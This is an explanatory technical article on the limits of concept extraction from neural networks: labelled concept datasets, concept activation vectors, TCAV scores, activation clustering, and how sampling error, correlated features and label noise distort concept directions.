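# Limits of concept-labelled datasets and clustering for extracting concepts from neural networks

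## Concepts, activations and what an exact group would be

Concept extraction means searching a trained neural network for properties that a person can name, such as "striped" or "has wheels". A network learns its task from examples, and nobody specifies which properties of the input it should use, so researchers try to find out afterwards which ones it uses. They may want to know whether the network relies on something it should not, or what its training data lacked. Some start from examples that a person has labelled with a concept. Others group inputs for which the network computes similar numbers, and leave a person to work out what each group has in common. Both approaches give approximate results, for different reasons.

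### Layers, units and activations

A small image classifier might take a photograph and return one of ten animal names, including zebra. It computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on new numbers. Each of these numbers is produced by a unit, which papers also call a neuron or, in image networks, a filter or channel. If the fourth layer has 200 units, it produces a list of 200 numbers for each photograph, called the layer's activation for that photograph. The activations for a thousand photographs form a table with a thousand rows and 200 columns.

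A function *h* turns the photograph *x* into the activation *h*(*x*), and a second function *g* turns the activation into ten scores, so the whole classifier is *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). If no connection bypasses the fourth layer, *h*(*x*) is the only information about the photograph that reaches the later layers. Two photographs with the same activation therefore get the same scores, and a property of a photograph that does not affect the activation cannot affect the scores.

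In many image networks, each unit applies one small filter at every position in the picture, so it produces a grid of values instead of a single number. Researchers either flatten the grid into a longer list or replace it with a summary such as its average.

### What counts as a concept

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, conceded that defining a concept precisely "is not easy" and listed desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own and resemble one another, and the concept should matter for the network's prediction. Later work is more formal. For Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, a concept is a function that gives every input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept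 Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a human concept as a set of inputs. The two definitions agree when the function takes only the values 0 and 1. They differ for an image of a zebra half hidden in tall grass, which a function can score at 0.4 but a set must either include or leave out.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines "concept" more broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts and need not have a natural human description. A network may well contain such units. But we can count errors only against a property that someone can judge present or absent, so for that purpose a concept is a property a person can name, treated as the set of inputs that have it.

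### Why researchers look at whole layers

The simplest way to search for concepts is to examine one unit at a time, for example by finding the photographs that give unit 17 its highest values and looking for what they share. Network Dissection, an early method, compares each filter's response map with hand-marked regions of the image and picks the concepts whose regions match best. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes it as the basis for many later methods.

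Fong and Vedaldi (2018) objected in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer channels than a complex scene has concepts, so at least some concepts must be represented by combinations of channels. They tested this mainly on AlexNet, an image classifier, using over 60,000 images annotated for 1,197 concepts. For each concept, they learned a weighted combination of a layer's filters and compared it with the best single filter, both at marking the pixels that show the concept and at deciding whether the image contains it. The combination did as well or better for 76% to 92% of concepts, depending on the layer and the task.

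That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so combinations should at least tie. The losses came mostly from concepts with few examples or from very small objects. The size of the gains is more informative, since even for plain colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single filters. Fong and Vedaldi also found that several concepts can share a filter, as when one late filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. They pictured concepts and filters as sets of images that partly overlap, with neither kind containing the other.

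The case against single units has weakened since. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) revisited InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's units were easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a unit's positive and negative values, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what units add to a language model's output and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most units have a single dominant role, though some are mixed.

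These findings are about whether each unit has one meaning. The evidence still favours looking for a concept across more than one unit. By Cammarata's own account, a network with little room has one unit for cars in general, while a network with more room has many units for specific kinds of car. Each of those units is readable, but the concept "car" covers all of them. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many units before a model gets a fact wrong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 open language models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

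Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, compare whole activations for a further reason. Collecting only the inputs with the highest values discards the rest of the activation, including the units that stay low. Two photographs may match closely across all 200 units without either ranking highest for any one unit.

A group of inputs can be defined too narrowly. *A Geometric View* studies sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large learned set. The inputs that switch on one unit can cover several unrelated concepts, while the inputs that share the same on-or-off state for every unit can be too few to match any concept. The paper proposes an intermediate level, which groups inputs that switch on a few chosen units and ignores the other units.

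### From labelled examples to a direction

The labelled route, which Kůr and colleagues call concept detection, begins with a concept chosen by a person. To study "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of striped things and random pictures for comparison. For some concepts they used only 30 images from a search engine. A collection of inputs marked as having or lacking a concept is called a labelled set, probe dataset or concept dataset, and the inputs on the "lacking" or random side are called reference examples. The network turns each picture into an activation, and a linear classifier looks for a flat boundary in the 200-dimensional activation space that separates the striped pictures from the reference examples. The concept direction, or concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to that boundary and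 points towards the striped side. Researchers can use it to test whether moving an activation slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for zebra. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) also describes a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation of the reference examples from that of the striped ones. With either method, the direction depends on the pictures used, and a new sample of random pictures gives a somewhat different direction.

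### From activations to groups

Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that the labelled route can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and found examples for. Their alternative, which starts without concept labels, cuts images of one class into segments at three levels of detail and passes every segment through the network. It then clusters the segments whose activations lie close together and discards those that fit badly. A person looks at each cluster afterwards and names it. For basketball images, the cluster that mattered most to the network's prediction showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. The attraction of this route is that it can find concepts like this one, for which few people would probably think to collect labelled examples. The naming step is imprecise, however. When 30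 people described such clusters in one word, on average 56% of them chose the most frequent word or a synonym. Bäuerle and colleagues follow the same route with whole inputs instead of segments, using a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions of activations. Their extracted groups are sets of inputs put together because their activations are similar.

### Purity and recall

Suppose the ten-animal classifier processes 1,000 photographs, of which 90 show something striped. One extracted group has 60 members, 54 of them striped. Two fractions describe how well the group matches the concept.

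- Purity is the share of the group's members that have the concept: 54 / 60 = 0.90. Statisticians call it precision.
- Recall is the share of all inputs with the concept that the group contains: 54 / 90 = 0.60.

The group includes six photographs that do not belong and misses 36 striped ones. Purity and recall are each of little use alone. A group holding a single striped photograph has a purity of 1.00 but a recall of about 0.01, while a group of all 1,000 photographs has a recall of 1.00 but a purity of 0.09.

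Labelling mistakes also affect both fractions. If the labeller overlooked ten photographs with faint stripes, four of them inside the group, the corrected purity is 58 / 60, or about 0.97, and the corrected recall is 58 / 100, or 0.58. These values change even though the group does not, and the four photographs inside it no longer count as the algorithm's errors.

### The exact group and the claim that nobody can obtain one

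Bäuerle and colleagues describe the ideal that extracted groups fall short of. If a layer has learned the concept "straight line", a perfect group for it would contain every input with a straight line (a recall of 1) and no other inputs (a purity of 1), and no second group would show the same concept. Without the last condition, a method whose groups may overlap could return the same 90 striped photographs twice, making one concept look like two. If a method puts each input in at most one group, a recall of 1 guarantees the last condition, because no striped photographs remain to form a second group.

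They then state that "perfect NAPs cannot be obtained" because no real-world data perfectly reflects a single concept and no perfect clustering for concepts exists. They give no proof, measurement or citation for either reason, so each needs examining.

The reason about data leaves out a step. An exact group for "striped" can include photographs that show more than stripes, since a zebra on grass belongs to the set of striped things just as much as a striped tile does. The trouble must arise because a clustering algorithm compares whole activations, and the grass affects the activation as well as the stripes. A zebra on grass may then end up closer to a horse on grass than to a striped cushion. How much this matters depends on which properties occur together in the collection and how strongly each one affects the activation.

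The reason about clustering could mean that no existing algorithm is good enough, in which case better ones could succeed, or that no algorithm could ever succeed. The definition itself allows success. If the layer gives striped and plain tiles different activations, almost any algorithm would sort fifty identical striped tiles and fifty identical plain ones into two exact groups. So the claim of impossibility can only be about real data and real networks. Neither reason covers a further source of error, which is that the layer may barely distinguish the two kinds of tile. If the classifier recognises zebras by their outline and stripes barely affect the fourth layer, even faultless clustering has little basis for separating striped tiles from plain ones.

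Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that, in their practical experience, the groups are interpretable and can therefore serve as a "building block for human-in-the-loop exploration" of what a layer has learned. They do not offer the groups as a complete list of a layer's concepts or as a means of evaluating a model quantitatively. The worked example suggests that a person inspecting a group can find what was wrongly included but not what was left out. Someone who opens the group of 60 sees mostly stripes, will probably name it correctly, and can count the six strays, but cannot tell from the group that 36 other striped photographs exist elsewhere in the collection.

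## Why a labelled set never isolates one concept

Bäuerle and colleagues point out that no single photograph shows only one concept. A labelled set can isolate a concept better than any of its photographs can, because a property that is equally common in, for example, the striped pictures and the reference examples does not help to tell them apart. How well a set isolates its concept therefore depends on how evenly all other properties are distributed between the two groups, and on whether the labels are correct.

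### What the difference of averages contains

The simplest concept direction is the average activation of the positives minus that of the reference examples. It is also the easiest to analyse, and it has a good justification. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) look for the direction that best predicts the activations from the labels, whereas a linear classifier predicts the labels from the activations. They prove that for yes-or-no labels, their direction is exactly the difference of averages.

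Suppose that every property adds its own fixed vector to the activation whenever an input has it. The concept adds *u*, and another property, such as grass, adds *v*. Let *p*₁ be the share of positives that have this other property and *p*₀ the share of reference examples that have it. With *c* for whatever all inputs have in common, the averages are:

- positives: *c* + *u* + sum of *p*₁*v* over all other properties
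- reference examples: *c* + sum of *p*₀*v* over all other properties

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

mean difference = *u* + sum of (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*v*.

The result is *u* alone only if every other property is equally common on both sides (or if the leftovers happen to cancel out).

In a finite sample, even properties unrelated to the concept will not be equally common in the examples with the concept and those without it. Suppose there are 1,000 such properties, each present in 5% of inputs and independent of one another and of the concept. Suppose also that each activation is the sum of the vectors for the concept and properties present, and that these vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular. Let *u* be the concept's vector, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the fractions of examples with and without the concept that have a given property. With *n* examples per side, *p*₁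 − *p*₀ averages zero but has a variance of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / *n*, or 0.095 / *n*. In the difference between the two sides' mean activations, *u* contributes 1 to the squared length and the thousand properties together add about 95 / *n*. The cosine between this difference and *u* is then about 1 / √(1 + 95/*n*), where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. If the two sides differ in size, each adds about 47.5 divided by its own number of examples to the squared length, in place of the 95 / *n*.

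| Positives | Reference examples | Cosine with *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.96 |

The row with unlimited reference examples describes a common situation. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of annotated images, has about 50 examples, while random pictures to use as reference examples are very easy to collect. They prove that the variance caused by sampling the reference examples falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is their number. Adding random pictures will therefore make the direction more stable across runs, but this stability is no evidence that it points at the concept, because the direction still reflects incidental features of the same 50 concept examples.

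Some of the assumptions are generous. A layer with 200 units cannot contain 1,001 perpendicular vectors, although the figures hardly change if the vectors overlap at random. The strength of the concept matters more. If the layer represents stripes only weakly, so that *u* is half as long as the other vectors, the cosine for 100 examples per side drops from 0.72 to 0.46.

### Properties that accompany the concept

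Adding more examples averages out chance associations but not real ones. Suppose grass appears in 60% of the striped pictures and 10% of the reference examples. If *u* is the direction for stripes and *v* the direction for grass, the difference between the two sets' averages contains *u* + 0.5*v*, and its cosine with *u* cannot exceed about 0.89 however many pictures the researcher adds. Four such properties would lower that maximum to 0.71. Pahde and colleagues prove that noise cancels on average if it is independent of the label, but grass doesn't meet that condition here because it appears more often with stripes.

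Associations like this seem to be normal in photographs. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear classifier for each of 148 kinds of object, collected pictures that it misclassified as containing the object, and trained a second classifier with those pictures as its positives. The second classifier for horses, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses. On average, the second classifiers were still correct on 74% of test pictures, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The surroundings must therefore carry a good deal of information about the object.

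A set that covers only some forms of a concept has the same defect. If the "striped" examples are zebras and tigers, with no shirts or flags, then nearly all positives have fur, and the formula treats fur the same way as grass. Shared position in the frame is a less obvious example. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, labelled skin photographs with dark borders and found that the resulting direction depended mostly on the top of the picture. Flipping the example pictures at random made the classifier more accurate, which suggests that the borders had appeared too often in one place.

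Some associations are inherent in the concept. Every wheel is round, so no choice of positive examples can separate "has wheels" from "has something round". The only way to balance roundness is to include round things without wheels in the reference examples.

### What the reference examples decide

The formula subtracts the reference examples, so the direction represents the concept *as opposed to* whatever they show. If all of the references are spotted and none of the positives are, the direction is *u* minus the vector for spots, and its cosine with *u* is 0.71. This direction would distinguish stripes from spots well but represent stripes themselves rather poorly. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting concepts in images, uses the examples of its other concepts as references, so each direction depends on which other concepts are included.

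Using random pictures as the reference set does not avoid the problem. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, and found that the direction for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". They concluded that the network had encoded the fact that an object has only one colour. It may have, but the formula would produce the same effect even if it had not. Suppose each picture shows one object in one of three equally common colours, and the network represents the colours with perpendicular vectors of equal length. Random pictures contain some blue and red pictures contain none, so the red direction has a negative blue component. The computed directions for red and blue then have a cosine of −0.5, although the network's own vectors for them have a cosine of 0.

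Sharing references between concepts causes the opposite distortion. In the example with 1,000 properties, two unrelated concepts with 100 positives each and the same 100 references get directions with a cosine of about 0.24, because chance features of the references affect both. Nicolson and colleagues saw something similar in skin images. With random references, their classifiers for medical concepts were right only 50–65% of the time, so they switched to images that experts had marked as lacking the feature altogether. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the directions for opposites now resembled each other. "Regular vascular structures" was closest to "irregular vascular structures", and they suspected that the shared references were the cause. The directions may also have been similar because images of either kind show vascular structures and the references show none, so both directions partly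 represent "has vascular structures".

### Borderline cases and differences between people

The discussion so far has left out borderline inputs, which neither clearly have the concept nor clearly lack it, and which people label inconsistently. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. A textbook chapter, *5.2 Nature of Categories*, reports that answers on borderline items changed up to 22% of the time over the two weeks between sessions.

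Differences between people can also be stable. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each question came up twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time, whereas agreement between people averaged 50%. The 50% figure is hard to interpret. Random pairs of people choosing between two answers should agree about half the time or more, yet the paper reports values down to 33% for some words, so its measure is probably stricter than plain agreement.

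The paper's other results do not depend on that figure. A statistical model that allowed for inconsistent answers sorted the respondents into 5 to 13 groups for each animal word, and the chance that two random people shared a group ranged from 14% to 70%. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, which is closer to what a labeller does. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. Few people notice such differences. Respondents expected about two thirds of others to agree with them across most of the range of actual agreement.

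Judging similarity is a different task from labelling photographs, and two people who disagree about how similar whales and finches are might still pick out the same pictures of finches. The contrast between high consistency within a person and low agreement between people nevertheless applies to both tasks. An inconsistent labeller's errors average out over many labels, but if a labeller always counts reddish-brown as red, a second set of labels from the same person will have the same boundary.

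Agreement also depends on the kind of concept. In *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for the visual reasons that AI models give, reviewers judged whether concept annotations were correct. They agreed 87% of the time on textures, materials and shapes and 80% on objects, but only 69% on "primitive" concepts such as colours and edges, which can be spread across a picture. Finer distinctions are also harder to agree on. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) had annotators assign cancer types to images generated from a network's activations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for one set of broad classes and 0.11 for a set of eleven subclasses.

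### Which label errors matter

Let *a* be the share of labelled positives that lack the concept and *b* the share of reference examples that have it. If the errors are random, the labelled positives are a mixture of true positives and true negatives in the proportions 1 − *a* and *a*, and the references are a mixture in the proportions *b* and 1 − *b*. The difference between the two averages is then 1 − *a* − *b* times the difference between the averages of the true positives and true negatives. This factor shortens *u* and everything that accompanies it equally, so the direction stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. A few striped pictures among random references therefore do little harm. If 9% of the references are striped and no positives are mislabelled, the difference shrinks to 91% of its length.

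In a small set, the shortening still makes the direction less accurate, because the sampling noise does not shrink with it. With 100 examples per side and 10% errors on each side, the cosine falls from 0.72 to 0.63, and returning it to 0.72 takes about 156 examples per side.

Label noise affects rare concepts most. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. For a concept present in half of all inputs, the factor is 0.6. For one present in a tenth of them, most positive labels are now wrong, and the factor is about 0.28. This may help explain a result in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped labels at random in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and trained networks to predict the concepts. The damage was very uneven, with about 23% of the concepts losing more accuracy than average. Park and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is the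 likely cause, and also that noise obscures rare concepts.

Labelling errors tied to another property turn the direction. Suppose grass appears with 10% of striped animals and 10% of plain ones, but the labeller mistakes some plain animals behind tall grass for striped ones, and these make up 20% of the positives. Grass now appears in 28% of the positives and 10% of the references. The difference is 0.8*u* + 0.18*v*, which points about 13 degrees away from *u*. Random errors at the same rate would not have turned it. Realistic mistakes are often tied to another property. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an annotator who records red wings as brown because of the lighting or the viewing angle.

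In the CUB dataset, an attempt to remove random labelling errors can introduce errors tied to species. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and a single non-expert crowdworker recorded 312 attributes for each photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) notes that one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous, so the paper took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, it labelled all crows as black-winged.

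Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original ones for the 112 attributes that remained after this processing. The two agreed on about 82% of the pairs of image and attribute. Keeping only the labels of which the worker was most certain raised this to just 84%, so guesswork is not the main cause. Saralajew and colleagues name three sources of disagreement:

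- Pose, an obstacle or low resolution hides the attribute in a particular photograph, but the species label still marks it as present.
- The vote erases differences within a species, for example between males and females.
- The crowdworker was wrong, as in one photograph that shows only a head but has labels for the body and tail.

In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen an attribute that the species label marked as absent. Voting averages out careless mistakes, but it adds errors that correlate with species, and therefore with head shape, habitat and everything else that photographs of a species share. Networks trained on the voted labels often used the head to predict attributes of the wings and tail.

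Annotators also often omit labels that apply. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) compared human labels with those of AI models and found that annotators had probably left out age group, gender or hair colour in many pictures where they had marked other personal attributes. Such pictures end up among the reference examples and increase *b*. These omissions are not random either, because the pictures show people more often than random pictures do.

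### What better-built sets leave behind

**Matched pairs.** The most direct remedy is to show the network the same input with and without the concept. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels every other property, so under the additive assumption a single pair gives *u* exactly. Pahde and colleagues made such pairs by adding a printed timestamp to skin images, brightening X-rays of hands, and exchanging one body part of artificial birds. They treated the difference within each pair as that pair's true direction, measured how closely a computed direction matched it, and averaged the results over the pairs. Averaging would be unnecessary if a concept added the same vector to every input. In a real network, stripes on a horse may change the activation differently from stripes on a cushion, so the pairs still have to cover many forms of the concept.

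When a concept is removed from an example, something else has to take its place, so the difference between the two versions also reflects the replacement. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) makes matched texts by replacing one key word of a definition with its antonym, so each pair differs in one word. If "cold" replaces "hot", the difference between the texts reflects both concepts. Editing can also introduce other differences. For example, stripes painted onto an image may have sharper edges than real ones.

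Nicolson and colleagues generate the synthetic images in Elements with a program that can make every combination of colour, shape and texture equally likely. This balances all the properties the program controls, and the labels contain no mistakes. It is unclear whether a direction found with these images also applies to photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite evidence that image networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones, so a direction that is accurate for drawn stripes may miss the stripes on a zebra. The dataset also lacks borderline cases, because the program never draws any.

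**Sets written by language models.** Photographs are of little use for abstract concepts such as betrayal, but a language model can write examples. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) used 20 sentences for each concept and 20 for a contrasting one. Twenty per side would give a cosine of only 0.42 in the calculation above, but a model can easily generate a thousand, which reduces sampling error. Patterns in the model's writing are harder to remove. If its sentences about betrayal usually involve a friend and a secret, and those about loyalty do not, friends and secrets become part of the direction, and a larger set from the same prompt will have the same problem. The same paper computes directions for concrete nouns by subtracting the average activation for 50 baseline words from the activation for the noun. The resulting direction also includes whatever else is unusual about the noun, such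 as its rarity.

A labelled set can be built from a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts, such as that zebras are animals and have stripes. A researcher can query it for everything striped, including things they would not have thought of, and then for plain things of the same types to serve as references. This improves coverage and weakens some of the associations between stripes and other features. But the facts describe kinds of things rather than particular inputs, a weakness shared by the species labels in CUB. A zebra photographed head-on at dusk therefore counts as striped even if its stripes aren't visible. If the graph is missing the fact that something is striped, that thing can end up among the references. Whoever compiled the graph also had to decide whether a young tapir, which has broken rows of pale dashes and spots, counts as striped, and careful labellers could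 reasonably disagree about that.

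## What imperfect labelled sets do to concept directions

Researchers mostly use a concept direction to test whether a network relies on the concept or to train it not to. An error in the direction can lead to a wrong conclusion about the network. The harm depends on how researchers compute and use the direction.

### From a direction to a TCAV score

The best-known use is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced together with the directions themselves. To test whether stripes matter to the ten-animal classifier's score for zebra, a researcher takes three steps:

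1. Compute the direction *v* from the labelled set. For a linear classifier that labels a picture striped if *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b* is positive, this is *v* = *w* / ‖*w*‖. The alternative is the difference of averages.
2. For each zebra photograph, compute the sensitivity *S*(*x*), which is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves along *v*.
3. Count the zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive.

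In symbols, with *g*ₖ for the part of the network that turns the activation into the score for class *k*:

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*g*ₖ(*h*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *g*ₖ(*h*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*g*ₖ(*h*(*x*)) · *v*

TCAV score = (number of inputs of class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of inputs of class *k*)

The gradient ∇*g*ₖ lists how fast the class score rises with each of the layer's numbers. A TCAV score near 1 means moving along the direction raises the zebra score for almost every zebra photograph, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. Researchers read 0.5 as no consistent effect. Since the direction varies with the random references, Kim and colleagues recommended repeating the procedure with new references and averaging the scores. A t-test then checks whether the result could be random variation.

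The score depends only on whether a concept raises the class score in each photograph, not on how much. A concept that slightly raises the zebra score in every photograph gets 1, while one that raises it a lot in 60% of them gets 0.6. If the class scores are weighted sums of the layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so a single direction can only score 0 or 1.

Because a TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, a tiny error in a concept's direction can make the score completely wrong. Suppose an imperfect labelled set gives a direction for stripes, *v*, that is the stripes vector plus 0.01 times the grass vector. Its cosine with the stripes vector is above 0.9999. If the network ignores stripes but grass raises the zebra score, every sensitivity is slightly positive and stripes get a TCAV score of 1. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the general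 problem that a concept's score includes the contributions of concepts correlated with it.

### A good detector can point the wrong way

A classifier and a difference of averages can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and stripes add 1 to the first and nothing to the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). Brightness varies from picture to picture, equally in both sets, and adds the same amount to both numbers. In the difference of averages, brightness cancels out, apart from sampling noise, which leaves (1, 0). A classifier can detect stripes better by subtracting the second number from the first, which removes brightness from every picture, but its direction, (1, −1), is 45 degrees away from the true one.

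Pahde and colleagues call anything like brightness in this example a distractor. They prove that logistic regression and support vector machines, two common linear classifiers, tend to produce the turned direction because it reduces the spread of their outputs. This can make the TCAV score badly wrong. If the zebra score rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and by 2 for each unit of the second, adding stripes raises it. But moving along (1, −1) changes it by 1 − 2 = −1, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

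Differences in scale between units cause a similar problem. If one unit's values are multiplied by a thousand, its part of the difference of averages also grows a thousandfold, which tilts the direction toward that unit, whereas a classifier without a penalty on large weights makes the unit's weight a thousand times smaller and tilts the direction away from it. Pahde and colleagues note that researchers commonly skip the rescaling that would lessen this problem.

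In tests on datasets of matched pairs, the difference of averages came closer to the true direction than a classifier's direction did at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, although the classifier separated the examples better. In tests that added more and more false positives to the labels for one concept, the classifiers' directions deteriorated quickly, but the difference of averages stayed accurate.

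To test how this affects TCAV, Pahde and colleagues generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes. A single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, determined the class, and all other parts were random. A network could succeed only by using that part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of averages gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifiers gave scores closer to 0.5. For ResNet18, all methods reached the maximum distance. Distance from 0.5 is a somewhat lenient measure, since a score of 0 counts as highly as a score of 1.

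The gains were clearest when Pahde and colleagues used directions to repair a network. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-image dataset, and VGG16 learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. It classified 82% of clean test images correctly, but only 28% when every image had a timestamp. They then trained it further with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp direction. This raised accuracy on timestamped images to between 30% and 37% with classifier directions and to 69% with the difference of averages, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most two points. The difference of averages had a smaller advantage in other networks. EfficientNet-B0 reached 72% with it and 67% with the best classifier, and in one test on a vision transformer a classifier was one point ahead. With real sticking plasters instead of added timestamps, all methods gave similar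 accuracy.

This advantage applies to distractors that are unrelated to the label. When grass tends to accompany stripes, it stays in the difference of averages, and a classifier may do better. In the earlier example, where grass appeared in 60% of the striped pictures and 10% of the references, the difference of averages could not exceed a cosine of 0.89 with the stripes vector. A linear discriminant is a classifier that gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within each set, as grass does here. It reaches a cosine of 0.98 if the stripes and grass vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and noise with a variance of 0.1 is added in every direction. If the two vectors were not perpendicular, removing grass would also turn the direction away from stripes. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

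### Two labelled sets for the same network

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), tested how much the choice of labelled set matters. They used one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and two collections in which people had marked objects and their parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two collections combined, they computed one direction from ADE20k and another from Pascal.

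All these directions detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC (the chance that a picture with the concept ranks above one without it) of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept were, on average, nearly orthogonal. The paper gives their mean cosine as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a table. Among the five concepts it lists individually, the cosine was 0.267 for ceilings and −0.024 for rocks.

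The layer has 512 units, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.08 is only slightly better than chance. If the two directions shared nothing except the concept's own vector, their cosine would be the product of their cosines with that vector. A value of 0.08 would then suggest that each direction has a cosine of about 0.3 with the concept's vector.

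The directions may be better than this disagreement suggests. Suppose units 17 and 42 both respond to ceilings and to nothing else. A classifier that uses only unit 17 and one that uses only unit 42 would detect ceilings equally well, but their directions would have a cosine similarity of 0. Logistic regression, which produced these directions, is also susceptible to the distractor problem. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the method and sampling, and partly from the datasets. Comparing directions from two halves of ADE20k would help to separate these causes. Whatever the cause, the choice between units 17 and 42 can still change a TCAV score if they affect the scene score differently.

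Other results in the paper are harder to attribute to the classifier. Network Dissection does not fit a direction, yet 60 of the 123 units that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined with it got very different names from the two datasets. Unit 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The name from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold in the other, which is evidence against such units responding to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained each scene by a weighted list of concepts. For hockey arenas, the concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal.

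Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the two datasets' contents are responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a labelled set that resembles the network's training data, but concede that few sets are available.

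A later study, *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, 2025), varied the class images instead of the labelled set. It used one labelled set to compute all the concept directions for 48 networks trained on three collections of skin images, then measured sensitivities on class images from each collection. The TCAV scores changed little when the class images came from a collection that the network had not trained on. This suggests that, once a researcher has a direction, the choice of class images may matter less than the choice of labelled set. However, the results are averages over several concepts, so opposite changes could have cancelled out.

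Labelled concepts are often harder for a network to detect than the classes they are used to explain. If a network recognises a bathroom by first finding a toilet, it ought to find toilets at least as easily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this with normalised average precision, which averages precision over all cut-offs as if every concept and class appeared in one picture in 365. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that best explained them ranged from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors. The gap was wider for the bird photographs in CUB, with 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

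These low figures are compatible with the high AUC values, partly because the 32 concepts were relatively common. Another reason is that a classifier can separate pictures well and still be wrong about most of the ones it accepts if the concept is rare. For example, suppose a classifier accepts 80% of the pictures with a concept and 10% of those without it. If only one picture in 365 has the concept, about 2% of the pictures it accepts are correct.

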